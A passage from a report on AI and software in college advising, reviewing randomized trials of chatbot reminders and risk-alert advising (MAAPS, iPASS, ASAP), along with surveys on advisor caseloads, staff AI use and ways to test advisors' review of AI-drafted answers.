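The chatbot probably helped a little. Students who got the messages were two percentage points more likely to attend tutoring, from a very low base, but the increase in tutoring explains only about a tenth of the rise in As and Bs. Their grades in other courses did not change, and neither did their chance of taking another course in the subject the next semester. Meyer and colleagues suggest that students followed the specific advice without picking up habits they could use elsewhere.

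The same data show that comparing students who reply with those who don't, as the University of Central Florida did with Knightbot, can be misleading. Among students in the chatbot group who stayed in the course, those who ever texted back earned about 80, against 71 for those who never did, and the gap was still 8.5 points after adjusting for background. About half the students replied, so even if they accounted for all of the 1.8-point average gain, they would have gained less than four points each. More than half of the gap must therefore come from differences between students who choose to reply and those who don't.

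A teaching assistant did most of the daily work, answering questions the chatbot flagged and reading every reply it had sent with high confidence. In a pilot semester, the chatbot often mistook questions about course deadlines for questions about university deadlines, so the teaching assistant spent the following summer expanding its knowledge base to fix this.

Even when the chatbot answered correctly, a person could still need to add to the answer. When one student texted that the university had dropped them from the course over unpaid tuition, the chatbot sent a link to the student finance office. The assistant then added that the professor could provide the online textbook in the meantime, so the student would not fall behind.

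After the pilot, this monitoring typically took less than two hours a week. The assistant also watched messages closely for two hours after each scheduled text, so that figure probably leaves out some on-call time. It also excludes the work of the professors who helped write the content, the analyst who prepared the daily data, and the staff member who directed the project. Meyer and colleagues list these contributions but don't add them up.

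### Why deadlines respond and graduation does not

Page and colleagues propose that students respond to a text when it comes from a sender they trust, concerns something that applies to them, and asks for a well-defined, required step with near-term consequences. The trials are consistent with this proposal but did not test it, because none randomly assigned students to receive the same reminder from a trusted or an untrusted sender.

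The third condition explains most of the pattern. A student with an unpaid bill may have forgotten it, and a text that explains the problem and links to the payment page removes that obstacle, though it doesn't help a student who doesn't have the money. A grade depends on weeks of reading, practice and attendance, and a single message can prompt only one of those steps. The course chatbot broke the semester into about 40 such steps, which may be why it moved grades slightly when the campus-wide one didn't.

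The payment reminder applied to few students, which partly explains why the trial found no effect on persistence. In the fall of 2018, 374 Atlanta students in the trial had an unpaid balance. About 187 of them were assigned to the chatbot, and they were ten percentage points less likely than the rest to lose their courses for non-payment within a week of the reminder, a difference of about 19 students. Even if all 19 stayed enrolled only because of the text, enrollment across the chatbot group of about 3,800 would have risen by half a point, too little for the trial to distinguish from chance. Keeping their courses may still have mattered a great deal to those students. A college that judges a reminder by its campus-wide graduation rate will conclude that it failed because of such a small change. A fairer test is whether the students with the problem solved it.

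### What these trials say about newer tools

None of these trials tested a generative advising tool. Their findings about reminders probably apply to one, but those about staffing apply less well. Reviewing a fixed set of approved answers gets easier as the set matures, which is why Perimeter needed no new staff. A language model can write a different answer each time, so checking one reply does not ensure that later replies are correct.

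The trials also mainly test outgoing messages. A typical student in the first Atlanta group received about 57 texts in the year and sent three, one of which was an open question. Replacing approved answers with generated ones would change only a small part of what these students experienced, and would be unlikely to change their grades by itself.

A college could test that change directly by keeping the same staff-written reminders for everyone and randomly assigning students to get answers from either the knowledge base or a language model. Staff would grade the answers without knowing which system produced them. The college would then compare the two groups by the share of answers that were wrong and the share of students who finished the task they had asked about.

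The smallest difference a chatbot trial can reliably detect depends on the outcome it measures. By a standard approximation, each group needs 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*² students for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d*, where *p* is the usual rate of the outcome.

| Difference to detect | Needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Students clearing a hold, from 37% to 45% | About 580 students |
| Four-year graduation, from 19% to 19.5% | About 98,500 students |
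| Wrong answers, between 3% and 5% | About 1,500 questions |

The Atlanta chatbot received more than 5,000 open questions in one academic year. A university that receives that many could compare the two systems' error rates within a year if most questions came from different students.

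## Randomized trials of advisors working with risk alerts

A text message can get a student to pay a bill on time, but a student failing because of a long commute or the wrong major probably needs an advisor. Several randomized trials have tested whether advisors achieve more when software helps them decide whom to contact and when. The software issued risk alerts or helped students plan their courses, and none of it used a language model to write answers.

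### Eleven universities and 10,946 students

The largest of these trials is Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success (MAAPS). The University Innovation Alliance (UIA), a group of large public universities, ran it at all 11 of its member campuses at the time, with a federal grant to Georgia State. *MAAPS Advising Experiment* (Rossman, Kurzweil and Lewis, 2023) presents the final results from Ithaka S+R, the research organization that evaluated the trial.

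In summer 2016 the universities listed about 20,000 incoming students who came from low-income families, were the first generation in their family to attend college, or both. The evaluators drew 10,946 of them by lot and randomly assigned half to the program. Each student in the program got a dedicated advisor, and most of these advisors started with caseloads of 150 or fewer. The program had three parts:

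- The advisor and the student regularly reviewed a personal plan of the courses she needed to graduate.
- Alerts, some of them from predictive software, told the advisor when a student was going off course.
- The advisor then contacted the student and offered help that fit the problem.

Students in the control group had only their university's usual advising, which typically meant larger caseloads, shorter meetings and less outreach.

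The evaluators later removed 457 students who turned out to be ineligible or never enrolled. Another 452 opted out or died, 294 from the program group and 158 from the control group, which left 10,037 in the final analysis. Using US Department of Education standards, Rossman and colleagues judged this imbalance too small to distort the results much.

Rossman, Alamuddin and colleagues (2021), in *MAAPS Advising Experiment*, had published the results after four years. The table combines the two reports.

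| Outcome | Universities | Usual advising | MAAPS | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade average after four years | All 11 | 2.87 | 2.88 | +0.01, could be chance |
| Credits earned after four years | All 11 | 109.5 | 109.5 | None |
| Graduated within four years | All 11 | 42% | 43% | +1 point, could be chance |
| Graduated within six years | All 11 | 70% | 70% | None |
| Grade average after four years | Georgia State | 2.94 | 3.10 | +0.16 |
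| Credits earned after four years | Georgia State | 85.5 | 91.1 | +5.6 |
| Graduated within four years | Georgia State | 29% | 33% | +4 points, could be chance |
| Graduated within six years | Georgia State | 61% | 68% | +7 points |

With about 5,000 students in each group, the trial could estimate the overall effect on graduation to within about two percentage points, so it would almost certainly have detected a real average gain of five points. MAAPS as these universities carried it out therefore did not raise graduation enough to justify hiring dedicated advisors across 11 campuses.

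### One campus out of eleven

Georgia State's seven-point gain comes from a trial of 964 students and has a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 13 points. By the approximation used above for chatbot trials, a trial of that size can reliably detect differences of about nine points or more. When a trial finds a significant effect smaller than it can reliably detect, the estimate is more likely to be too high than too low.

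Georgia State's graduation gain could also be luck, because the evaluators looked at 11 campuses. If MAAPS had no effect anywhere, there would still be about an 18% chance that at least one campus would show a graduation difference as unlikely as Georgia State's, and the evaluators did not correct the campus results for the number of campuses. But the difference in grades at four years was much less likely to arise by chance (p = 0.001), and it was concentrated in the lower half of the grade distribution, among the students the program was most meant to help. A gain was also most expected at Georgia State because it was the lead university. The graduation gain is probably real but somewhat smaller than seven points.

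Nearly all of the gain in graduation rates from MAAPS at Georgia State came from Black students. Their six-year graduation rate was 70% with MAAPS and 55% without it, while the rates for other students were 69% and 68%. Rossman and colleagues suggest that Black students benefited because they got more advising. Over four years, they averaged 47 logged instances of help each, compared with 42 for other students in the program, and 57% of them reviewed their degree plan every year, compared with 47%. These differences look too small to explain a gain of 15 points in one group and one point in the other. Black students at Georgia State also had a lower graduation rate to begin with, so more of them could benefit from help.

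Georgia State's results are also relevant to the concern that risk scores push Black students out of science majors. In spring 2020, 16% of Black students in the trial were majoring in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, the same share as other students. The university's alerts don't use race, so this result doesn't support models that do. A better test would compare Black students in the program with Black students in the control group.

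If Georgia State gained seven points and the average across all eleven campuses was zero, the other ten must have lost a little on average. Rossman and colleagues estimate that loss at one to two points and call it statistically significant. The significance is hard to accept because their margin of error for the gap between Georgia State and the other campuses is about a third of the margin for Georgia State alone, and a gap between two estimates can't be more precise than the weaker of the two. A rough calculation gives the ten campuses a margin of about two points either way, so the loss could easily be due to chance.

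At the University of California, Riverside, students in the program were five percentage points less likely than control students to have graduated or still be enrolled after six years. The difference came mainly from spring 2022, when 38 control students and 20 program students were still enrolled without a degree. The two groups graduated at almost the same rate, so the difference is weak evidence that the program did harm.

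### The claim of 2019

The organizers reported better results before the trial was over. According to UIA's *Proactive Advising*, five campuses had shown gains in grades and credits as of fall 2019, and the gains were statistically significant at the three that followed the program most closely. Those three had kept caseloads at 150, contacted students on a regular calendar, used predictive data and early alerts, and reviewed degree plans.

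The evaluators describe the same period more cautiously. In their four-year report, Rossman and colleagues write that two and a half years of data had shown "significant or near-significant" effects at Georgia State, Oregon State and Purdue. By the end of the fourth year, the effects at Oregon State and Purdue had faded. At six years, neither campus had a significant gain in graduation. The final report identifies most campuses only by number, but the campus with the same number of students as Oregon State shows a difference in graduation rates of less than one percentage point.

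The organizers' page still presents the three significant results without the later findings. A college that reads only that page would conclude that caseloads of 150 with alerts and degree plans reliably work, although two of the three results did not last. The claim was also weak from the start because universities were not randomly assigned to follow the program closely, and a campus that keeps its advisors and stays on schedule probably runs other things well too.

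The early lead in grades may have faded because the program stopped. Federal funding ended in spring 2019, and ten universities dropped the program after three years. If dedicated advisors help students only while working with them, the lead could shrink once the advising stops. A college would then have to pay for the program until students graduate to maintain the lead.

### Explaining Georgia State

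Rossman and colleagues attribute the difference between Georgia State and the other campuses to how well each university carried out the program. They offer several explanations, some better supported than others.

By the end of the second year, six of the 11 sites had lost advisors or other staff, and caseloads had risen far above the target of 150 students per advisor. New advisors had trouble building relationships with students they had inherited. Georgia State had turnover too. According to Schechtman and colleagues, it had three program advisors at any one time and five over the course of the trial, and one position changed hands twice within about a year. With some 500 students, each advisor had about 167, also slightly above the target. Turnover probably hurt where a university couldn't replace people quickly, but it doesn't necessarily prevent success.

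At eight universities, students kept their usual departmental advisor and also had a MAAPS advisor. Departmental advisors questioned why the new advisors were needed, and students often preferred the advisor they already had. At Georgia State and one other university, the MAAPS advisor was the student's only advisor. The other university saw no gain, but it had two MAAPS advisors instead of the planned three and set up its alerts late.

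A few universities had no working alert system for the first half of the program. Some had systems that did not notify anyone, so advisors had to search the data themselves. Others had several systems in different offices, and advisors had to piece the information together. Georgia State, by contrast, had used its tools for years.

At four universities, between a third and a half of the program's students had not met their MAAPS advisor in person by the end of the second year. At Georgia State, about 95% had met theirs in the first year. Georgia State's advisors did not contact their students more often than MAAPS advisors elsewhere, so the number of contacts alone can't explain Georgia State's result.

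Georgia State ran the program longest, but its end date is unclear. The final report gives both spring 2020 and the 2021–22 academic year. The earlier date fits the four-year report and Schechtman and colleagues' description of a trial lasting from 2016 to 2020. If the earlier date is right, Georgia State ran the program for one year longer than the other campuses, rather than three.

The pandemic disrupted advising for everyone from spring 2020, including the control groups. By then the other ten universities had stopped the program, and nearly four years of grades showed no average difference between the treatment and control groups. The pandemic may have hidden a small late effect, but it can't explain why the program had so little effect before then.

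The campus results don't support another possible explanation, that Georgia State's students had more room to improve. Only 61% of its control group graduated, but two other universities had similar control-group rates, 59% and 62%, and their estimated effects were both about two points below zero.

Only one of the 11 campuses succeeded, so any feature unique to Georgia State could explain the result equally well. The evaluators propose repeating the program at another university where the MAAPS advisor is the student's only advisor. Until someone does, the most defensible lesson for other colleges is that they have little reason to expect Georgia State's results if their advising office can't name one responsible advisor for each student or if its alerts reach nobody.

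### What the software contributed

The trial can't show that risk alerts caused Georgia State's gain, because students in its control group also had advisors who worked from data and contacted students first, though Rossman and colleagues note that they got less of this advising. Both groups benefited to some extent from the university's software, and they differed most in how much time and attention they got from an advisor. Georgia State had already cut its usual caseload from 700 to 300 students per advisor, and the program roughly halved it again.

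The seven points therefore mainly measure what smaller caseloads and regular degree planning add for students whose university already uses alerts. That reading allows a rough estimate of what an extra advisor achieves. Seven points among 488 students is about 34 more graduates. At the usual caseload, those students would take up about 1.6 advisors, and the program used three, or 1.4 more. Over four years, that is about 5.5 extra years of an advisor's work, so each extra year produced about six additional graduates. If the program ran for six years, the figure is about four. Given the confidence interval, it could be from one to 11.

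Advisors in the Georgia State program logged an average of 21 to 23 contacts per student over four years, of which the student initiated fewer than one. The rest began with a registration review, a scheduled meeting, an instructor's report or an alert. The published figures don't show how many began with an alert.

A second set of trials tested a similar question at California State University, Fresno; the University of North Carolina at Charlotte; and Montgomery County Community College in Pennsylvania. All three had joined iPASS (Integrated Planning and Advising for Student Success), an initiative that helped colleges adopt software for degree planning, alerts and advising. The research organization MDRC reported the results in 2020 in *Using Technology to Redesign College Advising and Student Support*. At each institution, a lottery assigned students to either the usual advising or an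 enhanced version that made more effort to bring them into contact with an advisor. The software was already in place for both groups.

The enhancements increased contact with advisors only modestly, and MDRC found no discernible short-term improvement in students' academic results. Because the two groups received nearly the same amount of advising, this result doesn't show that advising is ineffective. It does suggest that a college that already has the software will see little change if it asks its existing advisors to use it more. The trials also could not measure the effect of the software itself, because every group had it.

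### Very small caseloads without AI

The City University of New York's Accelerated Study in Associate Programs (ASAP) had a much larger effect without depending on AI. MDRC's 2015 evaluation, *Doubling Graduation Rates*, followed 896 low-income students at three of the university's community colleges, all of whom needed remedial courses. After three years, 40% of the students randomly assigned to ASAP had graduated, compared with 22% of the control group. In a later trial of the same model at three Ohio community colleges, the graduation rates were 35% and 19%.

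ASAP advisors had 60 to 80 students each, while other advisors at the same colleges had 600 or more. ASAP students reported meeting with an advisor an average of 38 times in the first year, compared with six times for the control group. Georgia State's MAAPS students had less contact than that over four years.

The trial tested small caseloads together with the rest of the ASAP program, so the whole 18-point gain can't be credited to caseloads. ASAP required students to attend full time, covered any tuition their grants did not, and provided free textbooks, tutoring and reserved places in certain classes. It also gave students free public transit cards if they attended their advising meetings. Community college students who need remedial courses also differ from students at large research universities, where most graduate anyway.

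ASAP cost about $16,300 more per student over three years than the colleges' usual services, but so many more students graduated that the cost per graduate was slightly lower. MAAPS and iPASS cost much less per student and had much smaller effects. No trial supports using alerts in place of spending like ASAP's.

None of these programs varied the software and the staffing separately. A college could do so by randomly assigning each student to an advisor with 150 or 300 students, and separately randomizing whether alerts are turned on for that student. If 61% of students would otherwise graduate, the college would need about 1,550 students to reliably detect a seven-percentage-point effect of either change on graduation. To learn whether alerts help more when advisors have more time, it would need about 6,200. MAAPS had enough students to answer both questions.

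### What advisors know that the records don't

If advisors accounted for most of the effect at Georgia State, it may be because they learned things in conversation that the alerts did not contain. Schechtman and colleagues tested this with the logs of 5,269 meetings mentioned earlier. For each meeting, the advisor marked which of 20 kinds of help they had given, such as advising the student to see an instructor, and could add a comment.

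The researchers first defined when an advisor's help shows expertise. A course recommendation, for example, must improve the student's results, and the advisor must have based it on something missing from the records, such as the student's interests. It must also work because of that knowledge, so recommending a course in which everybody gets an A doesn't count.

Nobody can observe these conditions directly, so the researchers tested for something that should follow from them. If an advisor knows more than the records contain, then her choices should help predict how a student will do, even between two students whose records look the same. The test works as follows:

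1. It pairs students in the same semester whose records from when they entered college are nearly identical, including high school grades, test scores and family income. It leaves out race, because Georgia State's alerts do.
2. For one kind of help, say a warning about progress toward the degree, it notes who got it that semester and who finished the semester with a grade average of at least 3.5.
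3. It tosses a coin for each pair. On heads, it swaps the two students' help, as if the advisor had warned the other one. It does this many times to create many shuffled versions of the data.
4. It measures how closely help and grades line up in the real data and in each shuffled version. If the advisor knew nothing beyond the records, the real data should look like one more shuffle. If the real data line up better than nearly all the shuffled versions, her choices contain extra information.

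The researchers ran the test for all 20 kinds of help, in both directions, because help that goes to students in trouble will line up with bad results. They also repeated it with a different outcome, whether the student enrolled the next semester, and corrected for the number of tests. After they removed students with missing data, 424 students and 3,507 meetings remained. Five kinds of help passed:

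| Help the advisor logged | What it predicted, among students with similar records |
|---|---|
| Developing or reviewing a degree plan | A high grade average that semester |
| Telling the student to make an appointment | A lower chance of a high grade average |
| Telling the student to correct a schedule | A lower chance of a high grade average |
| Warning about progress toward the degree | A lower chance of a high grade average |
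| Recommending a schedule | Enrollment in the next semester |

These five kinds of help made up 5,615 of the 8,385 acts of help in the data, or 67%, hence the estimate that two in three were plausibly expert. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. All five passed narrowly, with corrected p-values between 0.04 and 0.05, while advice to seek career counseling just missed at 0.053. The 67% also counts every instance of a kind of help that passed. Advisors routinely recommended a schedule to most students, so getting one can't show much about the advisor's judgment, although the contents of the schedule might.

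Help given in the first year did not predict whether students graduated within four years. The researchers think too much time had passed for any effect to be detectable.

### Why passing the test does not prove expertise

Schechtman and colleagues prove that data on actions and results can never settle the question alone. They construct two imaginary worlds that would produce exactly the same records. In one the advisor uses private knowledge to pick the right students, and in the other there is no private knowledge at all. Passing the test is therefore necessary for expertise, assuming that opposite effects don't happen to cancel each other out exactly, but other explanations can produce the same result:

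- **The student asked.** Someone who comes in to discuss next semester's schedule is already planning to return. Schedule advice would then predict enrollment even if the advice were useless.
- **The help worked for everyone.** If reviewing a degree plan raises any student's grades, then it will predict better grades even when advisors choose whom to help at random.
- **The help did harm.** Three of the five kinds of help predicted worse grades. Advisors may have chosen students in difficulty, or the advice may have been bad.

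The advisors' comments help separate these explanations. For the kinds of help that predicted worse grades, the comments mostly suggest that the students were already struggling. Advisors told students to make an appointment mainly because they had missed one or stopped responding, a reason given in 109 comments. One student had no permanent home, and another had stopped attending because they didn't have the books.

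Three cases show what a record would miss. One advisor noted that a student with a health condition "has to make sure all of their courses are in proximity" to avoid walking far. Another student wanted to skip a mathematics course in the fall because they needed a "break" from the subject, but the advisor saw that this would put the student behind and persuaded them to take it. An advisor let a third student withdraw from mathematics because the student was struggling and had a realistic plan to take it in the summer. A rule that treated every request to postpone mathematics alike would have been wrong for one of these last two students.

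The comments have limits too, because advisors wrote them only when they chose to and one researcher did the detailed coding of their reasons. To avoid reading expertise into every comment, the researchers also coded comments about three kinds of help that had clearly failed the test, and found much less of this varied, personal information in them.

A larger problem is that the test compared students only on what the university knew when they enrolled. It left out everything the university learned later, such as last semester's grades, which Georgia State's software could use. An advisor who warns a student about her progress after seeing a poor fall transcript would pass the test, although any alert system could have flagged the same transcript. Therefore, probably well under two-thirds of the help drew on knowledge no algorithm could have had, and the comments are better evidence that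 such knowledge exists than the percentage is.

The researchers also could not obtain the risk scores that advisors saw at the time, so they can't tell whether advisors followed, ignored or corrected the alerts. They recommend that future trials record what the software showed and how advisors used it, and assign advisors to students at random, which would help separate the effect of a good advisor from that of the tool. Even without a trial, a college can eventually see which alerts gave advisors no new information if the contact records it keeps for the yearly check of its risk model also include the date of each alert and a line on what the student said.

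## Surveys and training studies of advisors and students

A college would ask the same advisors who learn what student records leave out to review AI drafts, take over escalated conversations and read samples of old ones. How well they can do this depends on their caseloads and training. Surveys give rough information on both, but most ask about generative AI in general, such as ChatGPT, rather than a college's own advising tool.

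### Caseloads

The most quoted figure is a median of 296 students per full-time advisor. NACADA traces it to its own 2011 survey, so it is 15 years old. Newer figures come from *Driving Toward a Degree*, a recurring national survey by Tyton Partners, a consulting and investment banking firm that specializes in education. *Caseload Alignment for Holistic Advising and Student Success* (Newkirk-Kotfila, 2026) cites averages from the survey's 2025 edition, along with a recommendation and the experience of NASPA, the association of student affairs administrators where Newkirk-Kotfila works.

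| Figure | Students per advisor |
|---|---|
| Median for full-time advisors, 2011 | 296 |
| Average at public four-year colleges, 2025 | 286 |
| Average at public two-year colleges, 2025 | 319 |
| Typical averages at colleges that work with NASPA | 175 to 300 |
| Boyer 2030 Commission's recommendation for research universities | 250 |

A median and an average are too different to show whether advisor caseloads have changed since 2011, although they seem to have changed little. The median is the middle caseload, while a few very large caseloads can raise the average. For example, five advisors with 200, 250, 280, 300 and 700 students have a median caseload of 280 and an average of 346.

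There is no agreed standard for advisor caseloads. According to NACADA, a suitable caseload depends on which students the advisor has, whether the advisor also teaches or does research, and the advisor's other duties. Reviewing AI drafts is another such duty, which caseload figures don't show.

Advisors' caseloads are probably rising. Tyton Partners' *Career Readiness and Financial Pressures at the Forefront of Student Support* (2025), which draws on more than 3,000 students, advisors, faculty and administrators, reports that staffing shortages are pushing over 70% of large and public institutions to increase them. Advisors have named high caseloads as the main barrier to better advising every year since 2021. But when NASPA asked senior student affairs leaders in 2025 which issues mattered most, cutting caseloads came last, and only 20% of the 147 respondents called it very important. Newkirk-Kotfila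 suggests this is because some of them work at small colleges where caseloads are already low, and others lack the money to reduce them.

If an office has ten advisors with 300 students each, and every student sends three questions a year, it would have the 9,000 drafts of the earlier example. Prior review would then take each advisor roughly 30 hours a year. If half of the questions arrive in six weeks around registration, when students most want appointments, review would take each advisor two and a half hours a week during that period, as much time as ten 15-minute appointments.

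Many of the reviewers would also be new. In Tyton Partners' *Driving Toward a Degree 2024* (2024), nearly a third of advisors whose main job is advising had been in their post for less than two years, and a fifth of those with more than 400 students said they were unlikely to stay. At that rate, if a college trains its advisors only when it launches a tool, nearly a third of its advisors two years later will have missed the training.

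### What staff use and what they know of the rules

Surveys differ widely on how many staff use AI. In the 2024 Tyton survey, 49% of academic advisors and counselors had never used AI tools. A year later, only 10% of frontline staff used generative AI for job-related tasks, and 3% used the AI features in their advising software. Common reasons for not using AI were distrust, lack of training and poor integration with other systems. Yet 94% of respondents to a survey by EDUCAUSE, a higher education technology association, had used AI for work in the previous six months.

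Much of the gap comes from who answered. EDUCAUSE's *The Impact of AI on Work in Higher Education* (2026) covers all types of employees. Its questionnaire, *The Impact of AI on Work in Higher Education Survey*, let respondents choose student affairs, the registrar's office or IT as their area of work, but not advising. People interested in AI may also be more willing to fill in a survey about it, and a single use in six months counted as using AI. The true figure for advisors is probably somewhere between 10% and 94%, and rising. Tyton Partners announced its newest edition, *Driving Toward a Degree 2026*, on October 5, 2026, with a headline about colleges turning to AI, so the 10% may already be out of date.

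The EDUCAUSE results on rules are more worrying for oversight. The EDU Ledger's *Higher Ed Staff Embrace AI for Daily Work Despite Policy Gaps* reports that 54% of respondents were aware of their institution's policies on AI at work (its opening sentence wrongly says "less than half"). The Association for Institutional Research's *AI at Work in Higher Education* (2026) adds that 56% had done work with AI tools their institution does not provide. Since 10% said their institution provided none of the tools they wanted, at least 46% used outside tools even though their institution offered something they wanted.

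An office that has bought no AI advising tool may still be sending students AI drafts if its advisors paste students' questions into personal chatbot accounts and send back the answers. Nobody at the college has tested these chatbots, they have no approved documents to search, and the office keeps no log of the answers to sample.

Estimates of how many colleges have an AI strategy vary with the survey question. In the EDUCAUSE survey, 92% of respondents said their institution had a work-related AI strategy, a category that includes pilots (Colleges4us, 2026). *New Research Reveals AI Use Has Reached a Tipping Point* (D2L, 2026) presents a Tyton survey carried out with D2L, which sells learning software. In that survey, 32% of institutions had a central AI policy, and only 22% of faculty at those institutions called it effective. In *From AI Use to Funding Cuts*, Whitford (2026) notes that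 one in ten chief academic officers reported a centralized strategy. The three figures are compatible if most colleges are experimenting with AI and few have rules that cover everyone.

*Unmanageable Workloads Push Faculty Toward AI Use* (Whitford, 2026) describes a report by the American Association of University Professors in which many faculty members who use AI do so reluctantly, to cope with shrinking institutional support. Professors who adopt a drafting tool because they lack time are unlikely to spend the time it saves checking sources. Professors who advise also start with less preparation. Wallace's *Implications for Faculty Advising* reports that the 2011 NACADA survey showed little progress in professional development for them. Janet Schulenberg, who chaired the task force behind NACADA's new definition of advising, raised the same problem in *The Definition You've Been Waiting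 For*, an episode of the Adventures in Advising podcast. She asked whether explaining the general education curriculum to new professors is enough to call them trained.

*The Priority?* (Flaherty, 2026) reports on a survey of 271 student success administrators, most of them executives in student affairs. Nearly seven in ten saw significant or transformative potential for AI in general administrative and campus services, and advising was among the other promising areas. But many had not yet seen any gains for students.

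### What students ask, and whether they check

In the D2L survey, 61% of students used AI at least weekly, but this figure counts use for any purpose. No survey of a representative sample seems to have measured how many students ask AI about degree requirements, or how many check the answer before acting on it.

Arkansas State University's *The Rise of AI in Academic Advising*, on a page that promotes the university's online degrees, reports an October 2025 survey of 412 students who already used AI for academic or administrative help. The university calls the survey non-scientific. Of the 412 students, 41% (about 169) said they had followed AI advice that turned out to be wrong. Most of the 169 said it had wasted their time. About 12 missed a deadline, and about 10 enrolled in the wrong class.

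The 41% isn't an error rate, because a student who got one bad answer among hundreds counts the same as one who got a bad answer every week. Some of the advice may also have concerned coursework, and the figure leaves out students who followed wrong advice and never found out. Two-thirds of the misled students said that no advisor had corrected the mistake, which is plausible given how few students see an advisor. In Tyton's 2025 survey, less than half of students were aware of academic advising and 29% said they used it, although almost every institution offers it.

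Some students who do see an advisor don't mention what the AI told them. In *What Students’ Use of AI Reveals about Academic Advising and Judgement*, Irving-Walton (2026) draws on her own advising conversations at Teesside University in England. She writes that students increasingly ask AI first, to check their thinking or find a place to start, and that many play this down or hide it. She suggests that instead of asking "Did you use AI?", which students hear as an accusation, advisors ask how it helped them think and what didn't work. Her article is a reflection, not a survey, but the advice is easy to follow. When a student has a question about requirements, an advisor could ask what the AI said.

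A college could fill part of the gap by surveying its own students. Asking about the last time they used the tool would probably work better than asking about their habits, since most people like to think they check its answers. Students would write down what they asked, what the tool answered, and whether they looked at the catalog or spoke to anyone before acting.

### Eight weeks in New Mexico

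At the University of New Mexico, 15 advisors spent eight weeks learning to use GPT-4, with guidance and with each other's help, for degree planning, policy questions and drafting emails. They rated themselves on a five-point scale before and after:

| Self-rating | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 2.50 | 3.50 |
| AI literacy | 2.71 | 3.90 |
| Confidence | 3.07 | 4.00 |

The organizers also recorded that recruitment emails took minutes instead of hours, and participants described ethical guardrails as a new skill they had to learn. The pilot is decent evidence that advisors will take part in such training and feel better prepared afterward. But it had no comparison group, so some of the change could have come from everyone hearing more about AI during those eight weeks.

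The averages also raise a doubt about who answered. If 15 people each pick a whole number from 1 to 5, their average can't be 2.50 or 3.50. Assuming that each rating was a single question, all three "before" averages fit 14 respondents and all three "after" averages fit ten. If a rating combined several questions, the averages don't reveal the number of respondents in this way. If four people did drop out, and each had rated their confidence at 2, their absence alone would have raised the average from 3.07 to 3.50, which is nearly half of the gain.

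Even a solid gain in confidence would not show that the advisors catch more errors, because nobody gave them wrong drafts and counted the errors they caught. Eight weeks of useful emails give advisors a good reason to feel confident, but also a reason to check less. The experiments with wrong advice gave no evidence that confidence with technology or knowledge of AI protects people from it. Faster recruitment emails don't show that advisors catch more errors either, since few of them contain a rule that could be wrong.

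Measuring an advisor's confidence on each draft is useful because the office can compare how sure she was of each decision with whether she was right. Of the decisions she is 90% sure of, about nine in ten should be right. An advisor who is as sure of her mistakes as of her correct decisions needs to learn that more than she needs another lesson on the software.

### What training should cover

Staff have been asking for training for some time. Campus Technology's *Student Success Staff Tapping into AI Despite Lack of Institutional Support* (2024) describes a survey of 221 student success staff and leaders by EAB, the vendor of Navigate. EAB's research director said that advisors wanted both training and guardrails. In a survey by NCAN, whose members help students get into college, staff training was the top request, and respondents also wanted to be able to override the AI's decisions. UPCEA's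 *The Pulse of Higher Ed* recommends teaching staff how to use the tools, where policies apply, and what the risks are.

None of these sources tests a curriculum. The topics below are based on the errors and habits in the studies so far, and each comes with a case an office could use to test it.

| Topic | What advisors practice | Test case |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's known failures | Spotting old catalogs, another program's rules, and confident answers where the handbook is silent | A draft that applies last year's prerequisite |
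| Checking sources | Opening the cited page and comparing its year, program and campus with the student's | A real citation that does not support the claim |
| Refusing a draft | Discarding a draft that has no source, or that answers a question needing a conversation | A fluent reply to a student who asks whether to give up her major |
| Privacy | Knowing which tools the college has approved and what may go into them | A colleague's suggestion to paste a student's medical note into an outside chatbot |
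| Distress | Noticing a disclosure and bringing in the right person | A question about withdrawing from a student who adds that nothing matters anymore |

A general course on AI can't cover the tool's known failures, because they depend on the documents the college loaded into it. The list of errors from the pre-launch test is the best teaching material an office has, and it costs nothing extra. The office needs to update the list whenever the model or the catalog changes.

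Advisors need practice rejecting AI drafts because editing feels more productive, but softening the wording of a wrong answer doesn't correct it. They also need their supervisor's permission to discard drafts freely, especially if the office tracks how many each person approves.

When a student is in distress, the advisor should aim to make a good referral. Schulenberg calls mental health counseling "altogether different" from advising, and says that advisors should respect the limits of their expertise and connect students with specialists. Training should therefore teach every advisor whom to call, at what hours, and what to do after hours, such as at 9 p.m. on a Sunday. Professors who advise two dozen students need this training as much as full-time staff do.

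### Testing the training with planted errors

Planting errors in the live queue, where they are rare, shows whether reviewers stay alert. A test of training asks whether advisors can tell a wrong draft from a right one when they are looking, so wrong drafts can be common. An office could run one like this:

1. Staff write two sets of 40 drafts, each with ten wrong ones modeled on the tool's real mistakes.
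2. A random half of the advisors take the training this term. The others wait until next term but take both tests on the same dates, which shows how much scores improve with practice alone.
3. Within each half, some advisors start with one set and some with the other, so that a harder set can't pass for an effect of training.
4. An advisor gets credit for an error only if she says what is wrong with the draft.

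The 30 correct drafts matter as much as the wrong ones. The table shows a hypothetical advisor's score before training and three possible scores afterward. The last column is the share of wrong drafts she caught minus the share of correct drafts she wrongly changed.

| | Wrong drafts caught, of 10 | Right drafts changed, of 30 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5 | 3 | 50% − 10% = 40 points |
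| Judges better | 8 | 3 | 80% − 10% = 70 points |
| Suspects everything | 8 | 12 | 80% − 40% = 40 points |
| Only feels more confident | 5 | 3 | 50% − 10% = 40 points |

Training that consists mainly of warnings could easily make an advisor more suspicious of drafts without making her better at telling good ones from bad. She would catch more errors, but she would also spend time spoiling correct answers. An office that counted only the errors caught would consider her a success.

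By the approximation used for the chatbot trials, detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 80% takes about 96 wrong drafts in each group, or roughly ten advisors per group reading ten each. A pilot with 15 advisors, like New Mexico's, would need about 13 wrong drafts per person. If there are three right drafts for every wrong one, each advisor reads 52 drafts, which takes a little under two hours at two minutes each. If some advisors are much better than others, the test needs more advisors, and a small office can combine results over several terms.

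Advisors who join later can take the test before they approve drafts on their own. Everyone else can retake it with new errors after six months, since nobody knows how long the effect of such training lasts. An advisor who does well on the test but misses the errors planted in her live queue already knows how to check a draft, so she probably needs more time per draft.

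## How campuses staff and monitor tools in daily use

Staff who run a live AI advising tool have to check drafts, keep the tool's sources current, take over conversations it can't finish, read old conversations for mistakes, and decide when to take it offline. Most accounts of this work come from people who run or sell the tools, and the best evidence of failures comes from journalists who tested them.

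### Five ways to divide the work

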